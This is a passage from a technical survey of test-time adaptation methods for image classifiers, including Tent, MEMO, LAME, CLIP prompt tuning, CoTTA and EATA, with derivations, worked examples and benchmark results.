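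The step is small when the network is either very uncertain or very certain about an image. If all classes are equally likely, log p_k = −H for every class and the gradient is zero. For a prediction of (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005), the top logit changes by 0.008, compared with 0.23 in the example above. Images of intermediate certainty therefore dominate the update, and the most certain ones contribute little, although they are also the most reliable. Mummadi and colleagues (2021) replaced entropy with a loss whose gradient does not shrink towards zero for confident predictions, and added a diversity term and a small trainable module in front of the network. Their error on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C was 46.9%, while a carefully tuned version of entropy minimisation reached 54.7% in a comparison in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*.

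Tent cannot adjust each image's logits separately, however, because it updates γ and β using the whole batch. This shared update can correct some misclassified images if most of the model's top predictions are right, but it can turn some correct predictions into errors if most are wrong.

### Results

The table gives error rates in per cent at the highest severity, with offline adaptation for every method that adapts.

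| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| New statistics | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Confident predictions as labels | 15.7 | 41.2 |
| Test-time training with rotation | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues had measured an error of about 61% for a frozen ResNet-50. The best previous result from robust training, which added adversarial noise to the source images, was 50.2%. New normalisation statistics gave 49.9%, and Tent gave 44.0% online, so most of the improvement over the frozen network comes from the statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, the statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points that Tent gains, and the entropy steps account for the other three.

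Wang and colleagues also tested variations of the method. Errors rose when they left out the new statistics. Updating only the last layer reduced errors at first but increased them as the updates continued, and updating every weight never did better than the frozen model. To check that γ and β had not just adjusted to particular images, they adapted the network on a separate, larger set of images with the same corruption. The error on CIFAR-100-C then fell further, from 37.3% to 34.2%.

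Tent also helped with shifts other than corruption. A network trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST) had an error rate of 18.2% when frozen, 15.7% with new statistics, and 10.0% after Tent had gone through the target images once. For a network trained to label street scenes from a video game, Tent raised the overlap between predicted and true regions on real streets from 28.8% to 35.8%. Tent did not reduce the error on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNet-V2, which are newly collected sets of ordinary photographs.

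In the opposite direction, from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from the frozen model's 71.3% to 79.8%.

### The case for entropy, and where it fails

Wang and colleagues support their choice of entropy by observing that, on CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy are more often correct and stronger corruption raises both the entropy and the loss. They add that entropy, unlike an auxiliary task, concerns the classifier's own task.

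The first observation, that more confident predictions are more often correct, does not by itself show that minimising entropy will help. Suppose a network is right on 40% of its most confident predictions and 10% of its least confident ones. Confidence then tracks correctness well, but most of the gradient still pushes towards wrong classes. Changes in entropy and changes in loss were also only weakly correlated across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C (rank correlation 0.22), although both entropy and loss fell in most cases.

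The house numbers fit this reading. The model's top prediction was wrong on about seven in ten images at the start, so the entropy gradient favoured a wrong class on most images. But a high initial error isn't a sufficient explanation, because the frozen model's error was almost as high on CIFAR-100-C, at 67.2%, and Tent worked there. New normalisation statistics had already brought that error down to 42.6%, so the entropy steps started from mostly correct predictions. House numbers differ from handwritten digits in more than the offset and scale of the features. They are in colour, on cluttered backgrounds, and a network trained on plain digits has probably never learned features that cope with that. Rescaling its channels cannot create those features. A method that trained on labelled handwritten digits and unlabelled house numbers together reached an error of 38.7%.

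No single level of initial accuracy determines whether minimising entropy will help. SHOT's entropy term alone lowered accuracy on Office-Home, where the frozen model was 60.2% accurate, but raised it on VisDA-C, where the frozen model was 46.6% accurate. Adding the diversity term fixed the drop on Office-Home, which suggests that the predictions had become concentrated in too few classes, a failure that later work studied as collapse.

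### Pseudo-labels and careful tuning

Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own predictions as if they were true labels. A hard pseudo-label is the class with the highest probability. For a prediction p and a label q, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − q_k. With the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the hard label (1, 0, 0), a descent step changes the logits by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, which is a larger step than entropy minimisation gives. Users often train only on predictions above a confidence threshold.

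A soft pseudo-label is the whole set of predicted probabilities. If it comes from the current network and stays fixed during the step, then q = p and the gradient is zero. Soft labels can therefore update the network only if they come from an older copy of it or change along with the prediction. Entropy minimisation lets the label change with the prediction, and the entire gradient in the calculation above comes from that change.

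In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues compared these variants and proposed another. Their robust pseudo-label loss is (1 − pᵢ^q)/q, where i is the most probable class and q is now a number between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the hard pseudo-label gradient multiplied by pᵢ^q, so uncertain predictions count for less and no threshold is needed. On the four corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning, a frozen ResNet-50 had an error score of 69.5 relative to AlexNet. Soft pseudo-labels reduced it to 60.1, hard ones to 53.8 without a threshold and 51.9 with the best threshold, and robust ones to 49.7.

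The choice between robust pseudo-labels and entropy mattered less than the tuning, especially of the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. On the ImageNet-C test corruptions, Rusak and colleagues scored 50.5 with robust pseudo-labels and 51.6 with entropy, against 53.5 for Tent with its original settings. Entropy was slightly better on small datasets such as CIFAR-10-C. Both methods collapsed if adaptation went on for too long, so someone has to choose a stopping point. Rusak and colleagues chose theirs using labelled images from the tuning corruptions.

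Their other experiments show where methods of this kind can be expected to work:

- **Layers.** Updating γ and β gave a score of 48.9 on the tuning corruptions, against 51.5 for updating every weight and 60.2 for the last layer alone. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found that updating every weight did help. For a vision transformer adapted with its own self-supervised training loss, it was the best choice.
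- **Normalisation.** A small network with batch normalisation improved from 25.8% to 13.1% error on CIFAR-10-C with entropy minimisation. The same network with group normalisation started at 18.6% and reached only 18.0%.
- **Large training sets.** Robust pseudo-labels also helped a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, where new statistics do not, and lowered its score from 51.7 to 40.9.
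- **Calibration.** A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the average gap between the two grew from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points after adaptation, so the adapted network's confidence is a poorer guide to its errors.

Adaptation again raised error on some harder shifts. Rusak and colleagues assembled ImageNet-D, which contains pictures of ImageNet objects in six styles. With settings tuned on corruptions, adaptation improved EfficientNet-L2, a large network, on photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, but raised its error on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. The researchers suspect that poor initial predictions gave poor pseudo-labels, but a plain ResNet-50 started with a higher error on infographics, 89.6%, and improved to 85.1%. A frozen ResNet-50 often classified the style instead of the object, for instance by calling infographics "website",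 and training on such predictions strengthens the mistake.

### Conjugate pseudo-labels

Entropy is one of many losses that make a classifier more confident, and at first it was used simply because it worked. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022) searched for the best loss by experiment. They used a small neural network as the loss function. It takes the classifier's logits for one image and returns a number for the classifier to minimise. They trained this loss network with true labels on the CIFAR-10-C tuning corruptions, so that adapting with it reduced the error as much as possible.

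The learned loss gave 12.35% error on the test corruptions, against 13.14% for Tent. When Goyal and colleagues plotted it, it looked almost exactly like entropy with the logits divided by a constant, the temperature T, even though the search could have found a wide range of functions. Replacing the learned loss with this rescaled entropy gave 12.32% error. The resemblance to entropy held only for classifiers trained with cross-entropy; for a classifier trained with squared error, the learned loss looked like a negative square of the outputs.

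They explain this with a short derivation. Many training losses have the form:

L(h, y) = f(h) − y · h

Here h is the vector of outputs and y is the label. For cross-entropy, f(h) = log Σ exp(hᵢ), and for squared error, f(h) = ½‖h‖². If training has brought the loss close to its minimum, the derivative with respect to h is close to zero there, which means y ≈ ∇f(h). The outputs then reveal the label, and one can put ∇f(h) in its place:

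L_conj(h) = f(h) − ∇f(h) · h

The name comes from the convex conjugate of f. This expression is the negative of that conjugate, and ∇f(h) is the conjugate pseudo-label. For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the softmax output p, and L_conj is the entropy. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give f(h) = 3.17 and p · h = 2.65. The difference, 0.52, is the entropy of the prediction for the clear dog photograph from the introduction. For squared error, L_conj is −½‖h‖², as in the experiment.

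The derivation requires y ≈ ∇f(h) to hold on the target data as well, so the source model must already be close to a good solution there. A network that misclassifies 71% of house numbers is far from one, so its outputs are poor substitutes for the labels.

The temperature T mattered as much as the choice of loss. On CIFAR-100-C, plain entropy minimisation had an error of 41.2%, compared with 39.8% for robust pseudo-labels and 38.5% for a batch version of the method MEMO. When T was chosen on the tuning corruptions, the errors fell to 36.1%, 36.4% and 37.4% respectively, and most of the reported advantages over Tent disappeared. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature limits how far the updates can move the model, though they do not establish this. They also point out that a user without labels would have to guess T.

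The theory is useful for networks trained with less common losses. PolyLoss adds to the cross-entropy a term proportional to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. A network trained with it on house numbers had an error of 28.3% on handwritten digits. Entropy minimisation reduced this to 14.3%, and the conjugate loss reduced it to 10.7%. On ImageNet-C the gap was smaller, with errors of 45.5% for entropy minimisation and 44.0% for the conjugate loss.

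### MEMO: one image, many copies

Tent needs a batch, and in a stream of unrelated pictures there may be nothing to gain from one. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapted a network to each image separately, without an auxiliary task. For each image, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Make up to 64 altered copies, with random changes to geometry and colour.
2. Compute the prediction for each copy and average them.
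3. Take one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of this average.
4. Classify the original image, then return the weights to their source values.

MEMO minimises the entropy of the average prediction over altered copies of one image, whereas Tent minimises the average entropy of the predictions in a batch. If the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for another, the average entropy is only 0.33, because each prediction is fairly certain. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum entropy of 0.69. MEMO's loss is therefore low only if the predictions for the copies agree, as they should, since altering a picture of a dog does not change what it shows. SHOT's diversity term also uses the entropy of an average prediction, but maximises it, because predictions for different images should differ.

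The table compares ResNet-50 results. ImageNet-C scores are relative to AlexNet, and the ImageNet-R column gives the error in per cent on artistic renditions such as cartoons and embroidery.

| Method | Images per update | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | none | 76.7 | 63.9 |
| Mixed statistics from one image | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1 |
| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
| Tent, reset after each batch | 64 | 64.7 | 61.0 |
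| Tent, online | 64 | 54.4 | 57.7 |

Tent gains far more than MEMO from a steady stream of one corruption, where each batch carries information about the next. MEMO did better on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that share no distortion and that the standard ResNet-50 gets wrong. For a robust vision transformer, MEMO lowered the error there from 73.9% to 69.8%, while online Tent raised it to 82.1%. Averaging the predictions over the augmented copies, with no gradient step, did slightly better than MEMO, at 68.9%, so not all of MEMO's benefit comes from adaptation. On ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, the gradient step clearly improved on averaging alone.

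Adapting to every image is slow. With 64 copies, MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for correcting the statistics from one image. Most of the 0.97 seconds went into making the copies, and with four copies MEMO took 0.10 seconds. MEMO also has to reset the weights after each image. When Zhang and colleagues let the weights carry over from one image to the next, the network tended to end up predicting the same class for every input with complete confidence.

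## 2021 onwards: Adjusting features, prompts and outputs with all weights frozen

From 2021, several groups avoided the resets that MEMO needs by keeping every weight frozen. They adjusted the network's text input, features or output probabilities. Switching the adjustment off restores the source model exactly, and most of these methods need no backward pass. Mistakes can still build up, but only in the averages or examples that a method stores.

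### T3A: new vectors for the classes

The last layer of a classifier usually holds one vector ωₖ for each class k. It scores an image by the dot product z · ωₖ, where z is the vector of features from the layers before. The class vectors come from the source data and may fit the target data badly. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, proposed T3A, which builds new ones from the target images:

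1. Classify each image with the original class vectors. Scale its features to length one and add them to a set for the predicted class. Each set starts with the original class vector, also scaled to length one.
2. In each set, keep only the M entries with the lowest prediction entropy.
3. Average each set to get a new class vector cₖ, and assign the image to the class with the largest z · cₖ.

Iwasawa and Matsuo retrained only the last layer on labelled target images to find out how much changing it could achieve. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.9%, close to the 84.7% they got by retraining the whole network. The frozen features therefore already separated most of the classes. T3A, which uses no labels, gained much less, raising a ResNet-50's average accuracy over four such benchmarks from 68.6% to 70.1%.

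On one of the four datasets, photographs of wild animals taken at different locations, T3A lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 45.8% to 44.6%. Tent did worse, at 42.6%. The frozen model was wrong on more than half of these images, so many entries in T3A's set for each species probably came from other species. T3A also cannot correct a network that predicts a continuous quantity, because such a network has no classes to average over.

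### LAME: correcting only the output

Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, left the class vectors alone too and changed only the output probabilities. Their method, LAME, processes one batch at a time and carries nothing over to the next. Let qᵢ be the source model's probabilities for image i and rᵢ the corrected ones. LAME minimises:

Σᵢ KL(rᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ · rⱼ)

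KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as rᵢ moves away from qᵢ. The affinity wᵢⱼ is large if images i and j have similar features, so the second term rewards similar images for sharing a label. To find the minimum, LAME starts from rᵢ = qᵢ and repeats this update for every image i and class k until the values settle:

rᵢₖ ← qᵢₖ exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼₖ) / Σ_c qᵢ_c exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ_c)

Suppose the source model gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for lorry and 0.55 for car. The image has an affinity of 1 with two other images, each with a lorry probability of 0.9, and an affinity of 0 with the rest. The lorry term becomes 0.45 × exp(0.9 + 0.9) = 2.72 and the car term becomes 0.55 × exp(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.67. After one update, the image's lorry probability is 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.67) = 0.80.

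Boudiaf and colleagues designed LAME after finding that methods that update the network often did worse than no adaptation. They built twelve validation scenarios from three datasets, each with balanced or skewed class frequencies and with images in shuffled or correlated order. When they tuned Tent for one scenario and ran it in another, its accuracy was up to 66 points below the frozen model's. On a stream sorted by class, the entropy curves did not show that two of the three learning rates were ruining the model.

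They then fixed each method's settings to those with the best average over the twelve scenarios and tested it on seven new ones, including video. They tuned the settings on the original ResNet-50 and reused them for other networks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Original ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 from the Torchvision library | ViT-B/16 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 52.1 | 53.4 | 67.7 |
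| New normalisation statistics | 49.3 | 50.4 | not applicable |
| Tent | 49.7 | 28.5 | 54.0 |
| SHOT's entropy and diversity terms | 52.1 | 50.8 | 65.3 |
| Pseudo-labels | 52.2 | 45.5 | 69.9 |
| LAME | 55.7 | 57.7 | 71.2 |

The two ResNet-50s differ only in details of their training, but Tent lost 25 points on one and 2 on the other. LAME's settings carried over to every network.

LAME gained an average of 6.7 points on correlated streams, in which neighbouring images tend to share a class. On shuffled images with balanced classes, it did not help and could be about half a point worse than the frozen model. A shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes contains few pairs with the same label, so similar images often come from different classes. LAME takes about half the time and memory of Tent because it stores no gradients and needs no second forward pass. Some later forecasting methods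 also correct only the output, but they learn from outcomes that arrive afterwards.

### How CLIP classifies with text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify an image, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf". The text encoder turns sentence k into a vector tₖ, the image encoder turns the image into v, and the probabilities are:

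pₖ = exp(τ cos(tₖ, v)) / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(tⱼ, v))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and τ is a fixed scale. If τ = 100 and the cosines are 0.28 for dog and 0.26 for wolf, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Slightly different text vectors can therefore change the answer, so the wording of the prompt affects accuracy.

### Test-time prompt tuning

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, adjust the prompt separately for each image. Inside CLIP, the words "a photo of a" are four vectors of numbers, and a gradient step can change them like any other numbers. The method goes as follows:

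1. Make 63 randomly cropped copies of the image and classify all 64 versions.
2. Keep the 10% of versions with the lowest entropy, since a random crop may have cut out the object.
3. Average their probabilities and take one gradient step on the four prompt vectors to lower the entropy of this average, which is MEMO's objective.
4. Classify the image with the new prompt.

Shu and colleagues applied the same kind of objective to different parts of CLIP. Tuning the prompt gave the largest gain, and tuning the image encoder gave the smallest. The table shows accuracy in per cent for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder.

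| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, frozen | 66.7 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| 80 handwritten prompts, frozen | 68.3 | 49.9 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 69.0 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 47.9 |

Prompt tuning is clearly better on ImageNet-A, but combining 80 handwritten prompts without adaptation does slightly better on artistic renditions and sketches. On satellite images, the handwritten prompts reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for prompt tuning and 42.0% for the single prompt.

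Prompt tuning can also do worse than the frozen model. In a comparison on VLCS in *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (You, Lu and Huang, 2025), it lowered CLIP's accuracy from 81.0% to 72.5%. According to *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025), tuning on unlabelled data can make the outputs overconfident and wrong, and the altered prompts can then misalign the text and image vectors.

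### Caches of confident examples

Prompt tuning is expensive because each gradient step has to recompute the text vectors of all the classes. Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, replaced the gradient step with a small store of earlier test images. Their method, TDA, keeps two caches, both empty at the start:

- The positive cache holds up to a fixed number of image vectors for each predicted class. Once a class is full, a new image replaces the entry with the highest entropy if its own entropy is lower.
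- The negative cache holds images of moderate entropy. For each one, TDA marks the classes that received more than a threshold probability, as classes to distrust for similar images.

For a new image with vector v, the score of class k is:

sₖ = (CLIP's own score) + Σ a(v · q) over positive entries of class k − Σ a(v · q) over negative entries that mark class k

The function a(c) = α exp(−β(1 − c)) gives more weight to closer matches. With α = 2 and β = 5, a cached image with similarity 0.9 contributes 1.21, and one with similarity 0.6 contributes 0.27.

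*Bayesian Test-time Adaptation for Object Recognition and Detection with Vision-language Models* (2025) reports timings on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Prompt tuning took 572 minutes, or about 0.69 seconds per image, while TDA took 11.9 minutes, or about 0.014 seconds per image. The paper's own method took 2.9 minutes. Prompt tuning also used 21.4 GB of memory, compared with 0.75 GB for plain CLIP.

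Combining the final vectors of the altered copies directly also avoids the gradient step. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) introduced *MTA*, which searches for the point where these vectors are densest. MTA was faster and more accurate than prompt tuning.

*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that caches slow down as the number of classes grows, and lose accuracy when they hold too few images or wrongly labelled ones. Its method instead keeps one accumulated vector per class, much as T3A does.

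### NEO: subtracting a common offset

T3A and the caches need several images of each class before they have much to work with. A shift that moves the features of all images in the same direction is easier to estimate, because every image provides evidence about it. Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, keep a running mean μ of the features that enter the last layer and subtract it. For batch i, with features h:

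μ ← ((i − 1)/i) μ + (1/i) · (mean of h over the batch)

scores = last layer applied to (h − μ)

For example, suppose a network has two features, x and y, and its last layer outputs "lorry" if x + y > 0 and "car" otherwise. On clear images, two lorries have features (1, 0) and (3, 2), and two cars have (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). The classifier gets all four right, and the mean of their features is (0, 0).

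Fog now adds (−4, −2) to every image:

| Image | Clear features | Foggy features | x + y in fog | Answer in fog | After subtracting (−4, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | (1, 0) | (−3, −2) | −5 | car | (1, 0) |
| Lorry | (3, 2) | (−1, 0) | −1 | car | (3, 2) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (−5, −2) | −7 | car | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−3, −2) | (−7, −4) | −11 | car | (−3, −2) |

Both lorries have crossed the boundary. The mean of the foggy features is (−4, −2), which equals the offset, so subtracting it restores all four answers.

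Subtracting the mean of the noisy features works only if the clean features average to zero. Murphy and colleagues justify that assumption with neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the training error is close to zero. The features of each class bunch together, and the class means spread out evenly around a common centre. With cross-entropy loss, regularisation and equally common classes, that centre is the origin. Real networks show the pattern only partly, but it was close enough in one test on a vision transformer under strong noise. The cosine between the features of a noisy image and its clean original averaged −0.44. Subtracting the mean of the noisy features raised it to 0.49, while subtracting the true offset raised it to 0.51.

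If eight of ten images on a clear day show lorries, four of each kind above, and the other two show the two cars, the mean is 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (−2, −1) = (1.2, 0.6), even though there is no shift. Subtracting this mean moves the lorries at (1, 0) to (−0.2, −0.6), on the car side of the boundary, and accuracy falls from 100% to 60%. In fog, recentring the same mix of classes also gives 60%, but this is an improvement on the frozen model, which gets only the two cars right (20%). Recentring therefore does harm when the class mix moves the mean more than the shift does.

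Murphy and colleagues found that 50 images of a single class were enough to raise accuracy on the other 999 classes of ImageNet-C by more than three points. This fits the example, in which the errors fall on the common class, but an operator watching a queue of lorries cares mainly about accuracy on lorries.

With 512 images of each corruption, NEO raised the accuracy of a ViT-Base transformer on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%. Tent reached 56.3%, while T3A (55.2%) and LAME (54.2%) did slightly worse than the frozen model. NEO's gain varied widely by corruption, with accuracy rising from 32.6% to 58.2% on low-contrast images but only from 57.0% to 57.7% on images with Gaussian noise. On a ResNet-50, NEO raised accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, but Tent, which also corrects the earlier layers, reached 32.1%.

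NEO stores one extra vector. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, it needed no more time or memory than the frozen model. Across the Jetson and a Raspberry Pi, it used 63% less inference time and 9% less memory than the other adaptation methods. A variant for changing conditions gives recent batches more weight, but adds a setting to choose.

### Matching the correlations between features

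A shift can also stretch the features or change how they vary together, and subtracting a mean corrects neither. You et al. match the covariance matrix, which records the spread of each feature and how each pair varies together. They have no source data, so they match it to the covariance of the target images on which the source model is most certain. They show that this covariance is closer to the source covariance than that of uncertain images.

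Let μₜ and Σₜ be the mean and covariance of all the target features, and μₛ and Σₛ those of the confident ones. Writing each image's features as a row vector z, the corrected features are:

z′ = (z − μₜ) W + μₛ, with W chosen so that Wᵀ Σₜ W = Σₛ

If the covariances have eigenvectors U and eigenvalues Λ, one solution is W = Uₜ Λₜ^(−1/2) Λₛ^(1/2) Uₛᵀ. (The paper swaps the signs of the two exponents, which does not satisfy the condition.) For a single feature, W is the standard deviation of the confident values divided by that of the target values. If these are 0.5 and 0.25, the method doubles each target value's distance from the mean. You and colleagues fitted W by gradient descent in their experiments for numerical stability, so the method is not strictly gradient-free, but no gradient passes through the network.

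Averaged over three networks, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 66.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 38.9% to 42.6% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose only from 24.2% to 25.6%, while Tent reached 41.6%. The method did better with CLIP, raising accuracy on VLCS from 81.0% to 84.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, it added 0.07 seconds to a 5.7-second run and did not increase peak memory, while Tent added 9.2 seconds and about 4 GB.

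You et al. give two reasons for the weak results on corruptions. A linear map cannot undo a nonlinear shift in the features, and the target images that the model classifies most confidently may still be far from the source data. The second problem is probably worst on ImageNet-C, where the source models misclassified three in four images.

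## 2022 to 2023: Long streams, accumulated errors and resets

Tent usually improves accuracy on corrupted images more than methods that freeze every weight, but most tests reset it to the source model before each new corruption. In 2022, several groups tested it without the resets, and much of the improvement disappeared.

### One corruption after another

In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran a network through all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in a row, at the highest severity. The network classifies each batch, updates itself and moves on to the next, without being told when the corruption changes. The table shows error rates in per cent. CoTTA is the group's own method.

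| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | Impulse noise (3rd) | Defocus blur (4th) | Contrast (12th) | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 72.3 | 72.9 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| New statistics | 28.1 | 36.3 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Tent, reset before each corruption | 24.8 | 33.0 | 12.0 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| Tent, never reset | 24.8 | 28.6 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| CoTTA | 24.3 | 26.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 16.2 |

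Tent benefits at first from not being reset. The first three corruptions are all kinds of noise, so what it learns on one helps with the next. On most of the later corruptions, it does worse than new statistics alone. On the low-contrast images, both versions of Tent get the same pictures and minimise the same loss, so the eight-point gap comes entirely from what the version without resets carried over from the previous eleven corruptions. This gradual worsening, in which a model keeps learning from its own wrong predictions, is called error accumulation. On CIFAR-100-C, where the first predictions are less accurate, Tent's error on the last corruption was 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for the frozen model.

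Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on source data. A network could adapt to fog with every pseudo-label correct and still become worse on clear days. Niu, Wu and colleagues (*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, 2022) measured forgetting by adapting a ResNet-50 to corrupted ImageNet images and then testing it on clean ones. Tent lost accuracy on the clean images even when they reset it before each corruption. Without resets, its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images dropped to 0% after the first three corruptions.

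Tent also got worse over time when street scenes changed naturally. Wang, Fink and colleagues took a transformer trained to label every pixel in clear weather and showed it 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, going through the sequence ten times in all. In the first round, Tent's overlap between predicted and true regions at night was 40.2%, about the same as the frozen model's 40.3%. By the tenth round, Tent's overlap on the same night images had fallen to 29.8%.

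### CoTTA: a slow teacher and random restoration

CoTTA, short for continual test-time adaptation, keeps three copies of the network. The source model never changes, the student learns by gradient steps, and the teacher is a running average of the student. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. The source model classifies each image. If its confidence is above a threshold, the teacher's prediction for the image becomes the pseudo-label. If not, the teacher classifies 32 randomly altered copies, and their average prediction becomes the pseudo-label.
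2. The student takes one gradient step on all its weights to bring its predictions closer to the pseudo-labels.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's: θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student.
4. Each weight of the student returns to its source value with a small probability p, which Wang, Fink and colleagues set to 0.01.

The user receives the teacher's prediction. With the usual decay of α = 0.999, the student's latest weights make up only 0.1% of the teacher, so one bad batch hardly changes the pseudo-labels. After n updates, the source weights still make up αⁿ of the teacher, which is about 37% after 1,000 updates and 0.7% after 5,000. Random restoration works faster, returning each student weight to its source value about once every 100 updates when p = 0.01.

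In continual adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, Tent had an error of 20.7%. CoTTA's error was 18.3% with only the teacher, 17.4% with the altered copies added and 16.2% with restoration added as well. On ImageNet-C, averaged over ten orders of the corruptions, CoTTA had an error of 63.0%, compared with 66.5% for Tent and 82.4% for the frozen model. On the street scenes, CoTTA's overlap in fog was 70.9% in the first round and 70.8% in the tenth.

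The confidence threshold in step 1 is hard to set. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) reports that CoTTA's accuracy varies with the threshold, and that following the published procedure for choosing it did not reproduce the published values. The comparison in *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.62 on CIFAR-10-C but 0.1 on ImageNet-C.

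### EATA: fewer updates and a penalty

Niu, Wu and colleagues looked instead at which images the network learns from. When they adapted a ResNet-50 on only part of the data, the images with the lowest entropy helped most, and adding those with very high entropy reduced accuracy. Their method, EATA, gives each image a weight S and minimises S · H, where H is the prediction entropy:

- If H is above a threshold E₀, then S = 0 and the image has no effect. Otherwise S = exp(E₀ − H), so confident predictions count for more. The threshold is 0.4 times the maximum entropy, or about 2.76 for 1,000 classes.
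- If the prediction is too similar to the average of earlier predictions, S = 0 as well. The measure is the cosine between the two vectors of probabilities, and the limit on ImageNet is 0.05.

The second filter saves computation and probably also keeps common classes from dominating. If earlier predictions are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a cosine similarity of 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032 with their average, and the image passes the filter. If the predicted class has instead received twice its even share of the predictions, the cosine is about 0.063, and EATA skips the image.

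To limit forgetting, EATA adds a penalty to the loss:

β Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the source value of parameter i, and ωᵢ measures how important the parameter is for source-like images. Before adaptation, the source model labels a few hundred to 2,000 such images. The weight ωᵢ is the average squared gradient of the classification loss on these labels, which estimates the parameter's Fisher information. Parameters that strongly affect predictions for clean images therefore have to stay near their source values, while the others can move. These images need no human labels, but someone has to find them.

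On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the average error was 82.0% for the frozen model, 57.4% for Tent with a reset before each corruption, and 52.2% for EATA with the same resets. Without resets, EATA's error was 52.0%. On a stream that mixes all 15 corruptions, accuracy was 26.6% for EATA, 18.0% for the frozen model and 2.3% for Tent. EATA computed gradients for about half as many images as Tent, but this only reduced the running time from 113 to 102 seconds because the software needed an extra forward pass for the selected images.

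*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) found that EATA had the highest average accuracy on both single corruptions and sequences. CoTTA improved accuracy only moderately early in a sequence but later overtook the other methods.

### Streams ordered by class

Both methods still assume that each batch contains a mixture of classes. But on a motorway, a car's camera records mostly other cars for minutes at a time, and a wearable sensor can record hours of uninterrupted sleep. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method designed for such streams, with one part for the normalisation statistics and one for the updates.

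NOTE normalises each image separately. For each channel, it compares the stored mean μ̄ with the image's own mean over L positions. By chance alone, the two would differ by about s = σ̄/√L, where σ̄ is the stored standard deviation. NOTE ignores differences of up to 4s and corrects only for the excess. With μ̄ = 0, σ̄ = 1 and L = 64, s is 0.125 and the limit is 0.5. An image with mean 0.3 is therefore normalised with the stored mean of 0, and one with mean 2 is normalised with a mean of 1.5. NOTE treats the variance the same way. An ordinary image of a lorry thus keeps the features that identify it as a lorry, even if most of the images around it in the stream also show lorries.

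For the updates, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 images and their predicted classes:

1. While the memory has room, every new image goes in.
2. Once it is full, an image from a class that isn't the most common one in the memory replaces a random image of the most common class.
3. An image from the most common class replaces a random image of its own class with probability m/n, where m is the number of images of that class in the memory and n is the number seen so far.
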